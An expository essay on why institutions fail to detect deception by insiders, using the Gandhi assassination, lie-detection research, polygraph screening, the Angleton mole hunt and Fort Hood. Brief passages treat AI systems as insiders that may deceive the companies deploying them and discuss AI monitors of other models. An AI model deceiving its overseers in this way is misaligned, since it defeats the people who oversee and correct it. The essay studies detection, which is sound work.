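# Why institutions miss deception from inside their own ranks

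## What deception from inside is and how institutions look for it

Insider deception occurs when someone or something that an institution has let in, and to some degree trusts, deliberately misleads it. Spies inside intelligence services practise it, as do embezzlers and branch offices that send false figures to headquarters. AI companies now have to ask whether their own models do it. Institutions that watch closely for outside enemies have often taken years to notice insider deception.

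The assassination of Indira Gandhi, prime minister of India, is an example. In June 1984 she sent the army into the Golden Temple at Amritsar, the holiest Sikh shrine, to drive out armed separatists. Death threats followed. *Fear of Sikh extremists prompts tight security* (Globe and Mail, 1984) reported that month that government sources considered about 100 Sikh extremists still at large a major risk to her. H. D. Pillai, the officer in charge of her personal security, later said that the reorganized security arrangements were meant to stop an attack from outside, and that his team had not foreseen one inside the house (quoted in Bunn and Sagan, *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, 2014). On 31 October two of her own guards, Sub-Inspector Beant Singh and Constable Satwant Singh, shot and killed her as she walked from her residence to her office next door.

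Beant Singh and Satwant Singh already had access as guards. The Supreme Court judgment by Oza (1988), *Kehar Singh & Ors vs State (Delhi Admn.)*, describes how they came to be at the same gate that morning. Beant Singh exchanged duties with another sub-inspector. Satwant Singh, who was posted elsewhere, said he had dysentery and got the sentry booth by the gate because it was near a latrine. A week earlier, intelligence officers had reportedly warned Gandhi in writing about a different danger, that Sikh extremists in Canada were hiring foreign professionals to kill her. The report of this warning comes from a Calcutta newspaper story in Makeig (1984), *The Gandhi Assassination*, a Library of Congress compilation of press coverage.

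Pillai's account needs a correction, though. Raman (2020), in *The Assassination of Indira Gandhi*, an excerpt from the memoir of an Indian intelligence officer, recalls that officials did foresee an attack by Sikh members of Gandhi's guard and quietly moved Sikh officers away from her residence. Gandhi expressed misgivings, and the officers came back. Her security adviser, R. N. Kao, then ordered that a non-Sikh should accompany any Sikh officer posted close to her. A memoirist has reasons to make his colleagues look far-sighted, but Bunn and Sagan agree with him on the main point, that officials proposed keeping Sikh guards on the outer perimeter and Gandhi refused because it would contradict her claim to be a secular leader. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gandhi Slaying Report Stirs Furor*, a commission of inquiry found that her aide R. K. Dhawan had been instrumental in reposting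 the two men to her guard. A later investigation cleared him of any part in the plot. So some officials had foreseen the danger and taken a precaution against it, but two small changes to a duty roster were apparently enough to defeat that precaution.

### Insiders, monitors and honest mistakes

An insider is a person, a unit or an AI system with authorized access to an institution and some of its trust. A monitor is whoever or whatever has the job of noticing an insider's deception, such as a supervisor, a security office, an auditor, a board or another AI system. Deception means deliberately causing someone to hold a false belief. Satwant Singh did this when he faked dysentery, and when he reported for duty as a bodyguard while planning to kill the woman he guarded.

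Official definitions of the "insider threat" cover more than deception. The US Insider Threat Task Force's definition, quoted in Schouten (2019), includes people who use their access to do harm "wittingly or unwittingly", and Camp and Williams also count the unwitting insider in *A New Approach to Insider Threat Mitigation*. This makes sense for a security office, which wants to prevent harm whatever its cause. But it groups the clerk who props a door open for convenience with the thief who props it open for an accomplice, and only the thief will study the monitor and adapt.

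Internal deception comes from three kinds of insider. The most familiar is the individual staff member, such as an embezzler, a saboteur, or a mole, who works for one intelligence service while secretly working for another, as Aldrich Ames did at the CIA. The second is trusted sources and subordinate units. An agent abroad may invent reports, or a regional office may claim to have met targets it missed. This is harder for headquarters to detect because the false information is what it would normally use to check. The newest is AI systems working inside a company. A company that lets a model write code, run tests and report the results gives it the kind of access and trust it gives an employee, and may use another model, or a copy of the same one, to monitor it.

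People disagree about whether a machine can do anything on purpose, but a monitor can find some evidence of deception without settling that question. Honest mistakes tend to fall in every direction, while deceptive statements tend to favour the speaker. The same test works on people, though imperfectly, because an employee filling in an expense claim may well look harder for errors that cost him money than for errors that pay him, so the honest mistakes he leaves in can also favour him.

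The test doesn't work on a single incident, because the monitor sees a broken seal or missing money and has to guess at the intention behind it. Bunn and Sagan describe a case at the San Onofre nuclear plant in California in 2012, where engine coolant turned up in the oil system of a backup diesel generator. The coolant would have made the generator fail when the plant needed it. The company's internal investigation found only "evidence of potential tampering".

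Routine rule-breaking makes the guess harder still. In the mid-2000s Bunn visited a Russian nuclear institute where two radiation detectors, one American and one Russian, stood in the hallway to a vault of weapons-grade material. Every Thursday a neighbouring building that made medical isotopes released enough radiation to set off the American detector, so the staff turned it off that day and relied on the less sensitive Russian one. If a thief had turned it off on a Thursday, colleagues would have had no reason to suspect anything other than the usual precaution against a false alarm.

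Insiders seem ordinarily to exploit weaknesses their institution already has. *Insider Crime* (Hoffman, Meyer and colleagues, 1990), a RAND Corporation study of 62 crimes by employees against their employers, found that most took little planning. The perpetrators took advantage of existing flaws, above all lax supervision, which contributed to about a third of the crimes. The same laxity also provided an innocent explanation for any evidence they left. People tend to favor innocent explanations anyway because of what psychologists call the truth default, a passive presumption of honesty that holds until something triggers doubt.

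### What has to happen before anyone is caught

Detection begins when somebody notices a warning sign, an observation that is more common among deceivers than among honest insiders but is seldom proof. Somebody has to record it and report it to a person who can use it. That person has to combine it with other signs and see that together they could mean an insider is lying. Then someone must investigate, and someone with authority must act.

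If each of these seven links held nine times in ten, independently of the others, the whole chain would hold a little less than half the time. In practice, the links are not independent. A service whose members cannot picture a traitor among themselves will probably be bad at reporting, at forming the hypothesis and at investigating, all for the same reason.

Organizations are often better at noticing warning signs than at acting on them. Bunn and Sagan cite a study of insiders who had sabotaged computer systems in critical infrastructure. Supervisors or coworkers had noticed worrying behaviour in 97 percent of them before the attack, but the organizations had ignored it. The study covered only known saboteurs, so it does not show how many honest employees had also worried their colleagues. The signs were visible, but they may not have been enough to tell saboteurs from other employees.

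The Gandhi case has the same difficulty. According to the court's judgment, the conspirators had voiced their resentment openly, but anger over the temple was widespread among Sikhs that summer, and nearly all who felt it killed nobody. The two changes of duty also looked ordinary, because policemen do swap shifts and get dysentery. Only someone who compared the two changes with Kao's order in mind could have seen that two Sikh officers were arranging to share a gate that the prime minister was about to pass through. The Calcutta report could not establish whether the duty officer alone had approved Satwant Singh's move or whether his superiors also knew of it. Whoever approved it was most likely thinking about gunmen from abroad.

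### Misses and false alarms

A monitor can miss a deceiver by passing them as honest, or raise a false alarm by flagging an honest person or action as deceptive. Unless the evidence improves, it can reduce misses only by accepting more false alarms.

Removing every Sikh officer from Gandhi's residence would have prevented this miss, but it would also have treated a whole group of policemen as suspects because of their religion. Raman defends the removal as ordinary prudence and says that the British and American services had done similar things. Gandhi thought it would do too much harm. Bunn and Sagan conclude that leaders should not overrule security professionals for purely personal or political reasons. That advice is reasonable but incomplete, because the professionals here had proposed a very crude test. Kao's compromise was better because it left the honest officers in their jobs and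 required only that someone check the roster.

False alarms can also lead institutions to miss real threats. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters, all outsiders, cut their way to a building at the Y-12 site in Tennessee that holds enough weapons-grade uranium for thousands of bombs. They set off several intrusion detectors, but a new detection system had been producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the cameras guards would have used to check them had been broken for months. According to Bunn and Sagan, the guards had grown tired of checking. Guards inside the building heard hammering before dawn and took it for construction work. A security office that keeps accusing honest staff is likely to find that its warnings are ignored too.

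Institutions notice false alarms sooner than missed deception. A false alarm produces an aggrieved employee, and perhaps a lawyer, within days, but the damage from a missed deception may come to light much later or never. Suspicion also has a practical limit. Hoffman and colleagues observe that checks on staff can become so cumbersome that they impede the work they are meant to protect, and that no organization can operate without some trust in individuals at every level.

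### Why an insider is harder to see than an intruder

An insider already has access, so he avoids most of the steps that would expose an intruder. Fences, locks and passwords are designed to keep out people who aren't authorized to enter, so they don't stop him. When Beant Singh, one of Indira Gandhi's bodyguards, shot her in 1984, he used his service revolver and had no need to smuggle a weapon past security.

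An insider also knows the safeguards. Everyone at the Russian institute knew about Thursdays. Bunn and Sagan report that the computer saboteurs overwhelmingly used their knowledge of the security systems and created ways in that their employers did not know about. A defence designed against the attacks its planners could think of will do poorly against someone who has read the plan or helped to write it.

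Reputation also affects how people interpret evidence. Investigators treat a stranger's attempt to get himself stationed on the prime minister's path as a lead, but when a long-serving colleague asks for the same post and says he has a bad stomach, people believe him. Bunn and Sagan call this the halo effect: managers assume that employees they like are also trustworthy. In the Stanford Center for International Security and Cooperation's panel discussion *Insider Threats* (2017), Sagan said that Beant Singh was Gandhi's favourite guard, the one she talked to all the time.

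Years of honest service make treachery less likely, so reputation is useful evidence. But it reflects past conduct, and people change or come under pressure. Leonid Smirnov had worked for many years at a plant in Podolsk, near Moscow, and his employers trusted him when he stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from it in 1992.

### "Not in my organization"

Institutions differ in how ready they are to suspect their own people. In Bunn and Sagan's comparison, casinos and diamond mines assume that employees may be thieves, and accept that small thefts will continue despite screening and searches. Intelligence agencies and many nuclear organizations regard their staff as a carefully screened elite. They have good reasons to praise loyalty, since it keeps up morale and improves cooperation, and they sometimes like to think that rival services have less of it. After repeating this praise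 often enough, managers come to believe that insider threats exist only in other organizations, which Bunn and Sagan call the "not in my organization" assumption.

Talk of loyalty may be only part of the explanation. Casinos often catch dishonest staff, and each case corrects the assumption that staff are loyal. An elite service may go years between known betrayals, and it has a strong incentive to keep quiet about any it finds. When Sagan and Bunn spoke at Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, they were amazed at how few people there knew about the laboratory's own insider cases. Sagan told the Stanford audience that organizations dislike discussing such cases internally as well as in public.

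The assumption also persists in weaker forms. Managers who admit that an insider could betray them may still believe that a background check has dealt with the problem, although a check describes a person at one moment and many insiders turn only after years in the job. Other managers accept that one insider might betray them but not that several might do so together, as Gandhi's killers did. In a survey of nuclear security experts that Bunn and Sagan cite, most rated a single insider as a highly credible threat, but none gave that rating to a group of insiders working together.

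Guards are an awkward case because institutions hire them to do the watching. Bunn and Sagan report that in one database guards were responsible for 41 percent of insider thefts at guarded facilities outside the nuclear industry. The figure comes from the RAND study, where it is the share of all insider crimes against guarded targets, not only thefts. It is rough, because RAND chose the cases for their likeness to possible nuclear crimes, and Hoffman and colleagues call their results descriptive only. They also dropped 13 incidents because the victims, mostly banks and armoured-car companies, would not cooperate. Guards make up much of the workforce at armoured-car companies, so including those incidents might well have raised the share.

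Even a much lower figure would count against adding guards, the usual response to a threat. Sagan (2004) argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that more security forces may produce less security, partly because every new guard is a new insider with a weapon and a pass. Gandhi's protectors brought in extra personnel after the death threats of 1984. Beant Singh had guarded her for years, but Satwant Singh was a recent addition.

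## Why trust is usually right, and what suspicion costs

When Satwant Singh said he had a bad stomach and needed the post by the latrine, his colleagues believed him, as most people would. Timothy Levine, an American communication researcher who has studied lying for more than 30 years, argues that people usually believe one another and are usually right to. His truth-default theory holds that this habit serves people well, although it means they are occasionally deceived.

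### How the truth default works

Levine (2014) describes the truth default as a state in which the possibility of a lie does not come to mind at all. His collaborator David Clare tested this by exposing people to true and false statements, some plausible and some not, and asking them to list their thoughts. When nobody had first raised the subject of lying, fewer than 5 percent mentioned honesty or deception. Psychologists rely on the same habit when they hire assistants to pose as fellow participants in an experiment. Levine (2021) points out in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* that the real participants almost never suspect an impostor.

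Several things can trigger doubt. The speaker may have an obvious motive to lie or a shifty manner. The story may contradict itself or clash with something the listener knows, or a third party may give a warning. If the trigger is strong enough, the listener becomes suspicious and starts looking for evidence. It takes more evidence to call the statement a lie than to become suspicious. When that evidence doesn't turn up, Levine expects the suspicion to fade and the listener to go back to believing the speaker.

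An auditor might ask about a missing invoice, hear that it is in the post, and stop worrying. If another invoice goes missing in the spring, a different auditor may be just as easily satisfied. Unless the first auditor made a note, nobody will know that it has happened twice.

In *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, a summary on his website, Levine argues that defaulting to belief is good because communication could hardly work if people had to check every statement before acting on it, and because most people are honest most of the time. In his first experiment, as a graduate student, he and his colleague Steven McCornack made some participants suspicious and found that they still leaned toward belief. He attributed this to lazy thinking, and only later decided that leaning toward belief usually led people to the right answer.

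The evidence that lying is rare comes largely from asking people how often they lie. In a representative survey of 1,000 Americans, the most common number of lies reported for the previous 24 hours was zero, and a few prolific liars accounted for most of the total. Researchers have since found the same pattern in Britain, the Netherlands and American high schools. People may underreport their lies, but unless they do so enormously, honest statements still far outnumber dishonest ones.

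The psychologist Chris Street disputes the idea that belief is passive. He argues that people use reliable clues when they have them and otherwise make an educated guess, which favours honesty because most communication is honest. The two accounts predict much the same behaviour in ordinary life but would call for different remedies. Telling staff about past betrayals should make them more watchful if belief is a guess about how common lying is. It may not help if the question of lying never arises, because staff could know all about past betrayals and still not think of them when a colleague explains a missing document.

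An argument about everyday talk may not carry over to a nuclear plant or a spy service. Levine himself limits it in his 2021 article, saying that trust is beneficial where most people are honest and being fooled does little harm, while suspicion helps where deception is "pervasive or pernicious". Deception by insiders is rare in a spy service, which favours trust, but a single case can get agents killed, which favours suspicion.

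### How well people spot lies when they try

One weakness of suspicion is that people are poor at telling liars from honest people. The largest body of evidence on this comes from *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006), which combined the results of 206 documents covering 24,483 judges. In the typical experiment, some people lie and others tell the truth, usually in equal numbers, and strangers watch or listen and judge who is lying. The judges were right 54 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. They correctly identified 61 percent of the truths and 47 percent of the lies.

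Because judges lean toward belief, they are more accurate about truths than lies, a difference that Levine and his colleagues call the veracity effect. A judge who accepts most statements will be right about most of the true ones and wrong about most of the false ones, even with no skill at telling them apart.

Bond and DePaulo also found that in studies where judges caught more lies, they tended to believe fewer truths. They concluded that the studies differed mainly in how readily judges called something a lie, and much less in how well judges could tell lies from truths. Experience doesn't seem to help much, since police officers do no better than college students in these experiments, according to a summary by the National Communication Association.

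Bond and DePaulo also found that people who were motivated to be believed looked more deceptive. They think that judges look for a stereotype of the liar as tormented and anxious, and that an honest person with a great deal at stake can come to resemble it. An employee whose career depends on convincing a security officer of his innocence is in this position.

These experiments differ from working life in three relevant ways. The judges knew that their task was to spot lies, which by Levine's account had already pushed them out of their default of believing people. They still judged about 56 percent of messages true, a modest lean toward belief. Levine expects a much stronger lean outside the laboratory, and Clare's thought-listing study fits that expectation. The judges were also strangers to the people they judged, because Bond and DePaulo left out studies in which the two sides already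 knew each other. Finally, the judges had little to go on except what the speaker said and how. Levine and his colleagues found that people outside the laboratory usually discover lies later, from a confession or from evidence that contradicts the story.

The equal split of truths and lies is another artificial feature. No ordinary workplace has one lie for every truth, and a judge's overall accuracy depends heavily on the mix. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) re-examines Bond and DePaulo's data to consider what the equal split implies for the accuracy figures that psychologists have quoted for years.

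### Accuracy depends on how many people are lying

Hee Sun Park and Levine set out this dependence in a formula in 2001. As Levine, in *Deception and Deception Detection*, puts it in words, overall accuracy is the accuracy on truths multiplied by the share of messages that are true, plus the accuracy on lies multiplied by the share that are lies:

total accuracy = (share of truths × accuracy on truths) + (share of lies × accuracy on lies)

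In early experiments by Levine's group, judges were right about 67 percent of truths and 34 percent of lies. If half of all messages are lies, their overall accuracy is 0.5 × 67 + 0.5 × 34, or 50.5 percent, about what a coin toss would give. If only 1 percent are lies, it is 0.99 × 67 + 0.01 × 34, or 66.7 percent. Accuracy rises because more of the messages are true, not because the judges are better at detecting lies, and they still miss about two lies in three.

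If the same judges read 1,000 reports, 10 of them false, they would catch three or four of the false ones and wrongly doubt about 327 honest ones. About one in a hundred of the reports they doubted would be false, the same proportion as in the whole pile, so they would have done as well by picking reports to doubt at random.

Someone who believed every report would be right 99 percent of the time and would catch no lies. A supervisor who never thinks about deception is in roughly this position, which helps explain why trusting managers feel that experience supports them. Their trust is correct nearly every time, and they never learn of the few lies that succeed.

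The formula has held up in experiments that varied the share of lies. Levine, Clare and colleagues reported three such experiments, with 120, 205 and 243 people, in *The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy*. Judges could take part in the conversation or watch it. Accuracy rose in a straight line as the share of honest messages rose, whether or not the two sides knew each other.

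A judge who leans toward disbelief becomes less accurate as lies become rarer. In *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, Markowitz and Levine (2025) had Google's AI model Gemini 1.5 Flash judge people's honesty in 12 studies. In one of them, according to the Michigan State University news site MSUToday (2025), it identified 85.8 percent of lies but only 19.5 percent of truths. With equal numbers of truths and lies, it would be right about 53 percent of the time, much like a person. With 1 percent lies, it would be right about 20 percent of the time and would accuse about four in five honest people. The model is old, and it leaned toward belief when judging what people said about their friends. But the result is a reason not to choose any monitor, human or machine, by the share of lies it catches.

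### Knowing someone well

Institutions often rely on colleagues and supervisors to notice when something is wrong, reasonably assuming that people who have worked beside someone for ten years know what is normal for him. McCornack and Malcolm Parks questioned this in 1986 with a study of dating couples. They proposed that as a relationship develops, each partner grows more confident that they can tell when the other is lying. They thought this confidence makes partners more inclined to believe each other, and so worse at catching lies. Their results fit this proposal, since closeness raised people's confidence but not their accuracy.

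Dating couples are not colleagues, and later research has been less clear-cut. Cash, Spenard and Russell, who compared judgments of familiar and unfamiliar speakers, note that earlier studies found that familiarity affects accuracy. It could plausibly raise or lower it. A friend knows how someone usually talks and may notice a change, but he can also think of innocent explanations easily and has a reason to want one of them to be true.

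The kind of familiarity a monitor has seems to matter. In ten studies, Levine's group found that people judged honesty much more accurately when they knew enough about the situation to assess what the speaker said. A bookkeeper who knows the accounts can see that a payment makes no sense, even if she has never met the man who authorized it. His friend of twenty years may be certain that he is honest but have no idea how the accounts work. If the institution asks the friend, it will get a confident answer supported by little evidence.

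Questioning a suspect does not necessarily make deception easier to detect. Levine describes a "probing effect", in which people who see someone being questioned become more likely to believe the answers but no better at judging them. A security interview in which an officer asks a few general questions and hears calm denials could therefore leave the institution more trusting than before. Skilled questioning can help, however. In one study Levine cites, experts who could question possible cheaters freely were right more than 90 percent of the time, because they knew how to draw out confessions or statements they could check.

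### Whether distrust helps

Making people less trusting may make them worse at catching liars. In *The Limits of Conscious Deception Detection*, Stel, Schwarz and colleagues (2020) asked 93 students to watch eight videos of people denying that they had stolen $100. Half of the people in the videos had stolen it. Some students had to narrow their eyes while watching, which a small pilot study suggested would make them less trusting, and others had to open their eyes wide. On a scale from 1 to 7, the students who narrowed their eyes rated the honest people as more deceptive (4.15) than the liars (3.27), while the wide-eyed students rated the liars as more deceptive.

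A second experiment, with 54 students and silent videos, added a group with no instructions about their eyes. The squinting students again took the honest people for liars, while the other two groups could not tell liars from honest people. Stel and colleagues asked the students for their reasons and concluded that distrust had made them think harder and rely on false beliefs about lying, such as that liars avoid eye contact.

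Levine agreed that distrust hurts judgments of honest people but doubted the rest. Hundreds of results show people doing slightly better than chance, and here they were doing far worse. He also didn't think false beliefs could explain this. Looking away has almost no connection with lying, so a judge who relies on it should end up near chance. The judge could do much worse only if the honest people in the videos happened to look away unusually often. With so few people on film, the videos could easily include too many awkward honest people or smooth liars.

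Stel and van Dijk (2021), in *Response*, replied that Levine was comparing different things. A suspicious person is unsure of someone's motives and looks for information, whereas a distrustful person already expects the worst. They added that one of the false beliefs, that liars move their hands more, is the opposite of the truth, so relying on it could make people worse than chance at spotting lies. They also pointed out that false beliefs had explained only part of the effect in their data.

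The distinction between suspicion and distrust is useful, and the Angleton case below supports it. But Levine's argument about the size of the effect is stronger. The second experiment used four videos and had only about nine students for each combination of instruction and honest or lying speaker. It also failed to reproduce the benefit of trust found in the first. And squinting at a video is very different from working in an office where the security staff think somebody is a traitor. Evidence on people who are distrustful by temperament also supports Levine. *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?* describes a replication in which trusting people believed more of what they heard, true or false, but were neither better nor worse at telling the difference.

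Levine thinks that suspicion lowers accuracy on truths and raises it on lies, and that these effects roughly cancel out. They do so only where truths and lies are equally common. Suppose a stern briefing makes judges ten percentage points worse on truths and ten points better on lies. Among 1,000 employees, of whom 10 are deceivers, the judges would catch one more deceiver and doubt 99 more honest people. Whether that is a good trade depends on what the institution does to the people it doubts.

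### Ten spies among ten thousand

A better test would ease the problem, and for decades American security agencies have hoped that the polygraph was one. The machine records heart rate and other bodily responses during questioning, and an examiner infers from the charts whether the person is lying. The National Research Council's official review, *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), concluded that such tests can tell lies from truth at rates "well above chance, though well below perfection" when the questions concern a specific incident and the subject has no training in beating the test. Screening employees is harder because the examiner has no particular event to ask about and must ask general questions, such as whether the person has ever revealed classified information to someone unauthorized.

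The council worked through an imaginary case of 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies. It assumed a test more accurate than the evidence supports and considered two settings for it.

| Setting | Spies who fail | Loyal staff who fail | Spies who pass | Loyal staff who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive, to catch most spies | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | 8,392 |
| Strict, to spare loyal staff | 2 | 39 | 8 | 9,951 |

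At the sensitive setting, the test catches eight of the ten spies, but 1,606 people fail it. Only about one in 200 of those people is a spy. The test wrongly fails only 16 percent of loyal employees, but because there are 9,990 of them, that amounts to 1,598 people.

The strict setting fails only 41 people and classifies more than 99.5 percent of the workforce correctly, so it looks better to the personnel office, but it also clears eight of the ten spies. Passing lowers the chance that an employee is a spy only from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,245. A pass is therefore very weak evidence that someone is not a spy, although a manager may well treat it as proof. Aldrich Ames passed two polygraph tests while he was spying for Moscow.

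Doctors face the same problem when they screen for uncommon diseases, so they give a more accurate second test to everyone who fails the first. The council found no such test to follow the polygraph. If the polygraph were repeated, its errors the second time would probably be related to those of the first. Someone whose heart races at the first accusation is likely to react the same way to the second, and a spy who has trained himself to stay calm can do so twice. If the errors were unrelated and the second test worked equally well, about six of the eight spies would fail again, along with some 256 loyal employees, and about one in 40 of the remaining suspects would be a spy.

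The real test is likely to do worse than the imaginary one. All 57 studies the council used to estimate accuracy concerned specific incidents, mostly mock crimes in which participants had little to lose. The council also found reason to worry that spies could learn to defeat the test, and some evidence that truthful people may react as liars do if they belong to a stigmatized group or if others believe they are guilty.

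The council still saw some uses for polygraph screening. It may deter spies from applying and frighten some employees into admissions, at least as long as they believe it works. But if managers believe in it too, they may relax their other precautions. Congress told the Department of Energy, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, to revamp its polygraph programme in light of the findings, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009).

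### What each error costs

The council called the choice between the two settings unacceptable, but an agency that uses such a test has to choose one. The sensible choice depends on how much harm each setting's errors would do.

Moving from the strict setting to the sensitive one catches six more spies and flags 1,559 more loyal employees, or about 260 for each extra spy. The sensitive setting is therefore better than the strict one only if missing a spy does more than about 260 times as much harm as flagging a loyal employee. The strict setting flags about 20 loyal employees for each spy it catches. If missing a spy does less than about 20 times as much harm as flagging a loyal employee, the agency would do better not to test at all.

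The same reasoning applies to a single suspect. Let *p* be the probability that he is a deceiver, *M* the cost of leaving a deceiver alone and *F* the cost of acting against an honest person. Acting makes sense when the expected cost of doing nothing is greater than the expected cost of a mistake:

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*

If missing a deceiver does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, the institution should act once the probability of guilt exceeds 1 percent. If the two are equally harmful, it should wait until the suspect is more likely guilty than not.

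How much evidence an institution should demand before acting depends partly on the harm a false alarm would do, which the institution can reduce by choosing a milder response. Security officers sometimes overlook this when they argue for acting on very little evidence because a mole can do enormous damage. Quietly checking travel records against expense claims takes a few hours, and the suspect never hears of it. The institution should demand much more evidence before suspending him or removing his clearance, because even if he is innocent, the rumour will follow him for the rest of his career. The council likewise advised that a failed polygraph should lead only to a detailed investigation, and never by itself to action against the employee.

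False alarms harm the agency as well as the suspect. The council warned that agencies could lose highly skilled people, either because a test had cast suspicion on them or because they feared that one would. A service that recruits Russian speakers to work against Russia, and then suspects them for speaking Russian, may damage its work more than a mole would.

### The Angleton mole hunt

The CIA came close to doing this in the 1960s. James Angleton, who ran its counterintelligence staff from 1954 to 1974, knew from experience that a trusted friend could be a traitor. Kim Philby, the British secret service's representative in Washington from 1949 to 1951, had lunched with him regularly while working for the Soviet Union. Philby fled to Moscow in 1963.

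By then Angleton had a new source, Anatoliy Golitsyn, an officer of the KGB, the Soviet security service, who had defected in Helsinki in December 1961. Golitsyn said that the KGB had an agent in the CIA known as Sasha, who had served in Germany and whose surname began with K. He also warned that the KGB would send false defectors to discredit him. Angleton believed him, and in 1964 the CIA and the FBI set up a joint search for the mole. The fullest public accounts are Tom Mangold's *Cold Warrior* (1991) and David Wise's *Molehunt* (1992). By the usual figures, about 40 officers came under suspicion and the investigators looked closely at 14.

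A surname beginning with K and a posting to Germany are very weak evidence. Germany was the centre of the CIA's work against the Soviet Union, and many of the officers doing that work had Slavic or Central European backgrounds. Peter Karlow, who had lost a leg in the Second World War, matched both details, and the CIA forced him out in 1963. Paul Garbler, the agency's first station chief in Moscow, was sent to Trinidad. Richard Kovich, who had handled several Soviet agents, stopped getting promotions. Garbler and Kovich did not learn for years why their careers had stalled.

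None of the three was a mole. In 1980 Congress allowed the CIA to compensate officers it had wronged, under a provision that people at the agency nicknamed the Mole Relief Act. Garbler and Kovich received payments soon afterwards, and Karlow received his, with a medal, at the end of the decade.

Yuri Nosenko, a KGB officer, suffered most. He had first met CIA officers in Geneva in 1962, and he defected early in 1964, shortly after President Kennedy's assassination. He said he had seen the KGB's file on the assassin, Lee Harvey Oswald, and that the KGB had never recruited Oswald. Golitsyn and Angleton believed Nosenko was the false defector Golitsyn had predicted. If they were right, Moscow might be hiding a part in the president's murder, and the potential harm from believing a liar seemed almost unlimited.

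In April 1964 the CIA locked Nosenko up without charge or trial. It held him for more than three years, first in the attic of a house in Maryland and then in a concrete cell it had built for him in Virginia. His interrogators told him he had failed a polygraph. John Hart, a CIA officer who later reviewed the case, told a House committee in 1978 that they had planned to say this whatever the result. A new review by the agency's security office cleared Nosenko in 1968. The CIA then compensated him and hired him as a consultant.

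Nosenko's interrogators had decided he was a plant, so they were no longer suspicious in Stel and van Dijk's sense of being unsure of his motives and looking for information. Richards Heuer, a CIA officer who at first thought Nosenko a plant and later changed his mind, reviewed the reasoning in *Nosenko: Five Paths to Judgment* (1987). Gaps in Nosenko's story counted against him, and his valuable information could count against him too, since the KGB might have given it away to make him credible. If investigators reason this way, it is hard to see how an honest defector could clear himself. Heuer came to think that Nosenko had revealed far more than the KGB would have sacrificed.

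The hunt also produced false alarms abroad. Golitsyn had reported a Soviet spy at the Norwegian embassy in Moscow, and Angleton suspected Ingeborg Lygren, a secretary who had worked there. The Norwegian police arrested her in 1965 and released her after about three months for lack of evidence. In 1977 they arrested another former embassy secretary, Gunvor Haavik, who confessed to spying for the Soviet Union for decades. Golitsyn's tip had been correct, but the investigators suspected the wrong woman, and Haavik went on spying for another 11 years.

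General vigilance also failed to catch traitors nobody was looking for. Larry Wu-tai Chin, a translator for the CIA's foreign broadcast service, spied for China throughout Angleton's time and retired in 1981 with his reputation intact. Clare Edward Petty, one of Angleton's own staff, eventually concluded that the likeliest mole was Angleton himself, who had done so much to paralyse the CIA's Soviet operations. No good evidence supports that conclusion, but Petty reached it by reasoning much as Angleton had taught his staff to reason.

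Angleton's defenders have a case. In the early 1960s, Western services discovered that Philby and George Blake in Britain and Heinz Felfe in West Germany had been working for Moscow, so it was sensible to ask whether the CIA had a mole too. Golitsyn's Sasha seems to have existed, and was most likely Alexander Kopatzky, also known as Igor Orlov, who had worked for the CIA in Berlin as a contract agent rather than a staff officer. Nosenko had lied about his rank and about a telegram recalling him to Moscow. Tennent Bagley, his first CIA handler, still argued in *Spy Wars* (2007) that Nosenko was a plant. Angleton also did not act alone. Bagley's division, which ran operations against the Soviet Union, held Nosenko with the approval of senior officials.

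These points justify an investigation, but not what the CIA did to the people it investigated. It could have examined Karlow's and Garbler's records without wrecking their careers, and tested Nosenko's information without putting him in a cell. Defenders also point out that nobody has publicly identified a Soviet mole among the agency's staff officers in Angleton's years, but we would expect that if there was no such mole to find.

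The hunt may also have helped later moles. Postmortems of the Ames case, including the congressional inquiries of 1994, list a reaction against the Angleton years among the reasons CIA officers were slow to suspect one of their own. Officers had seen what a mole hunt did to innocent colleagues and did not want to start another. This explanation is plausible, but much of the evidence for it is what people remembered after a disaster, and officers who had missed a mole had good reason to blame a man who had left 20 years earlier and had since died. People who liked and trusted their colleagues would probably have been slow to suspect them anyway. Investigators were also still willing to suspect other agencies' staff after the Angleton years. In the late 1990s the FBI pursued an innocent CIA officer for spying that its own agent Robert Hanssen had done.

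## Warning signs that are noticed but never put together

Angleton's investigators ruined careers because of a surname and a posting to Germany. Forty-five years later, Army officers and FBI agents had much better evidence about Major Nidal Hasan, an Army psychiatrist, but did very little with it. On 5 November 2009, he opened fire on soldiers preparing to deploy at Fort Hood, a base in Texas, killing 13 people and wounding more than 30.

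Hasan hid his plan to attack but not much else. He argued for his views in class and used his own name when he wrote to a terrorism suspect. Even so, the information did not reach people who could have acted on it.

### What the Army knew about Hasan

*A Ticking Time Bomb* (Lieberman and Collins, 2011), the report of a Senate investigation, concluded that the Defense Department and the FBI together had enough information to detect Hasan's turn to violent extremism but failed to understand it or act on it. Hasan trained at Walter Reed, the Army hospital in Washington, from 2003 to 2007. A supervisor there twice tried to persuade him to leave the military. In his last month, he was supposed to lecture on a psychiatric topic but instead spoke about the Koran and warned that Muslim soldiers might kill their comrades. That August, as a new fellow at the military's medical university, he gave a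 talk asking whether the war on terror was a war on Islam. His classmates protested so strongly that the instructor stopped him after two minutes. Some of them later reported to superiors that he put his religion above the Constitution.

He was also bad at his job. The directors of both his training programmes ranked him in the bottom quarter, and he sometimes could not be found when he was on call. Yet his evaluation for 2007–08 placed him among the better fellows and praised his work on Islam as potentially valuable to military strategy. The only fault recorded in his last two evaluations was that he had not taken a fitness test. The Army promoted him to major.

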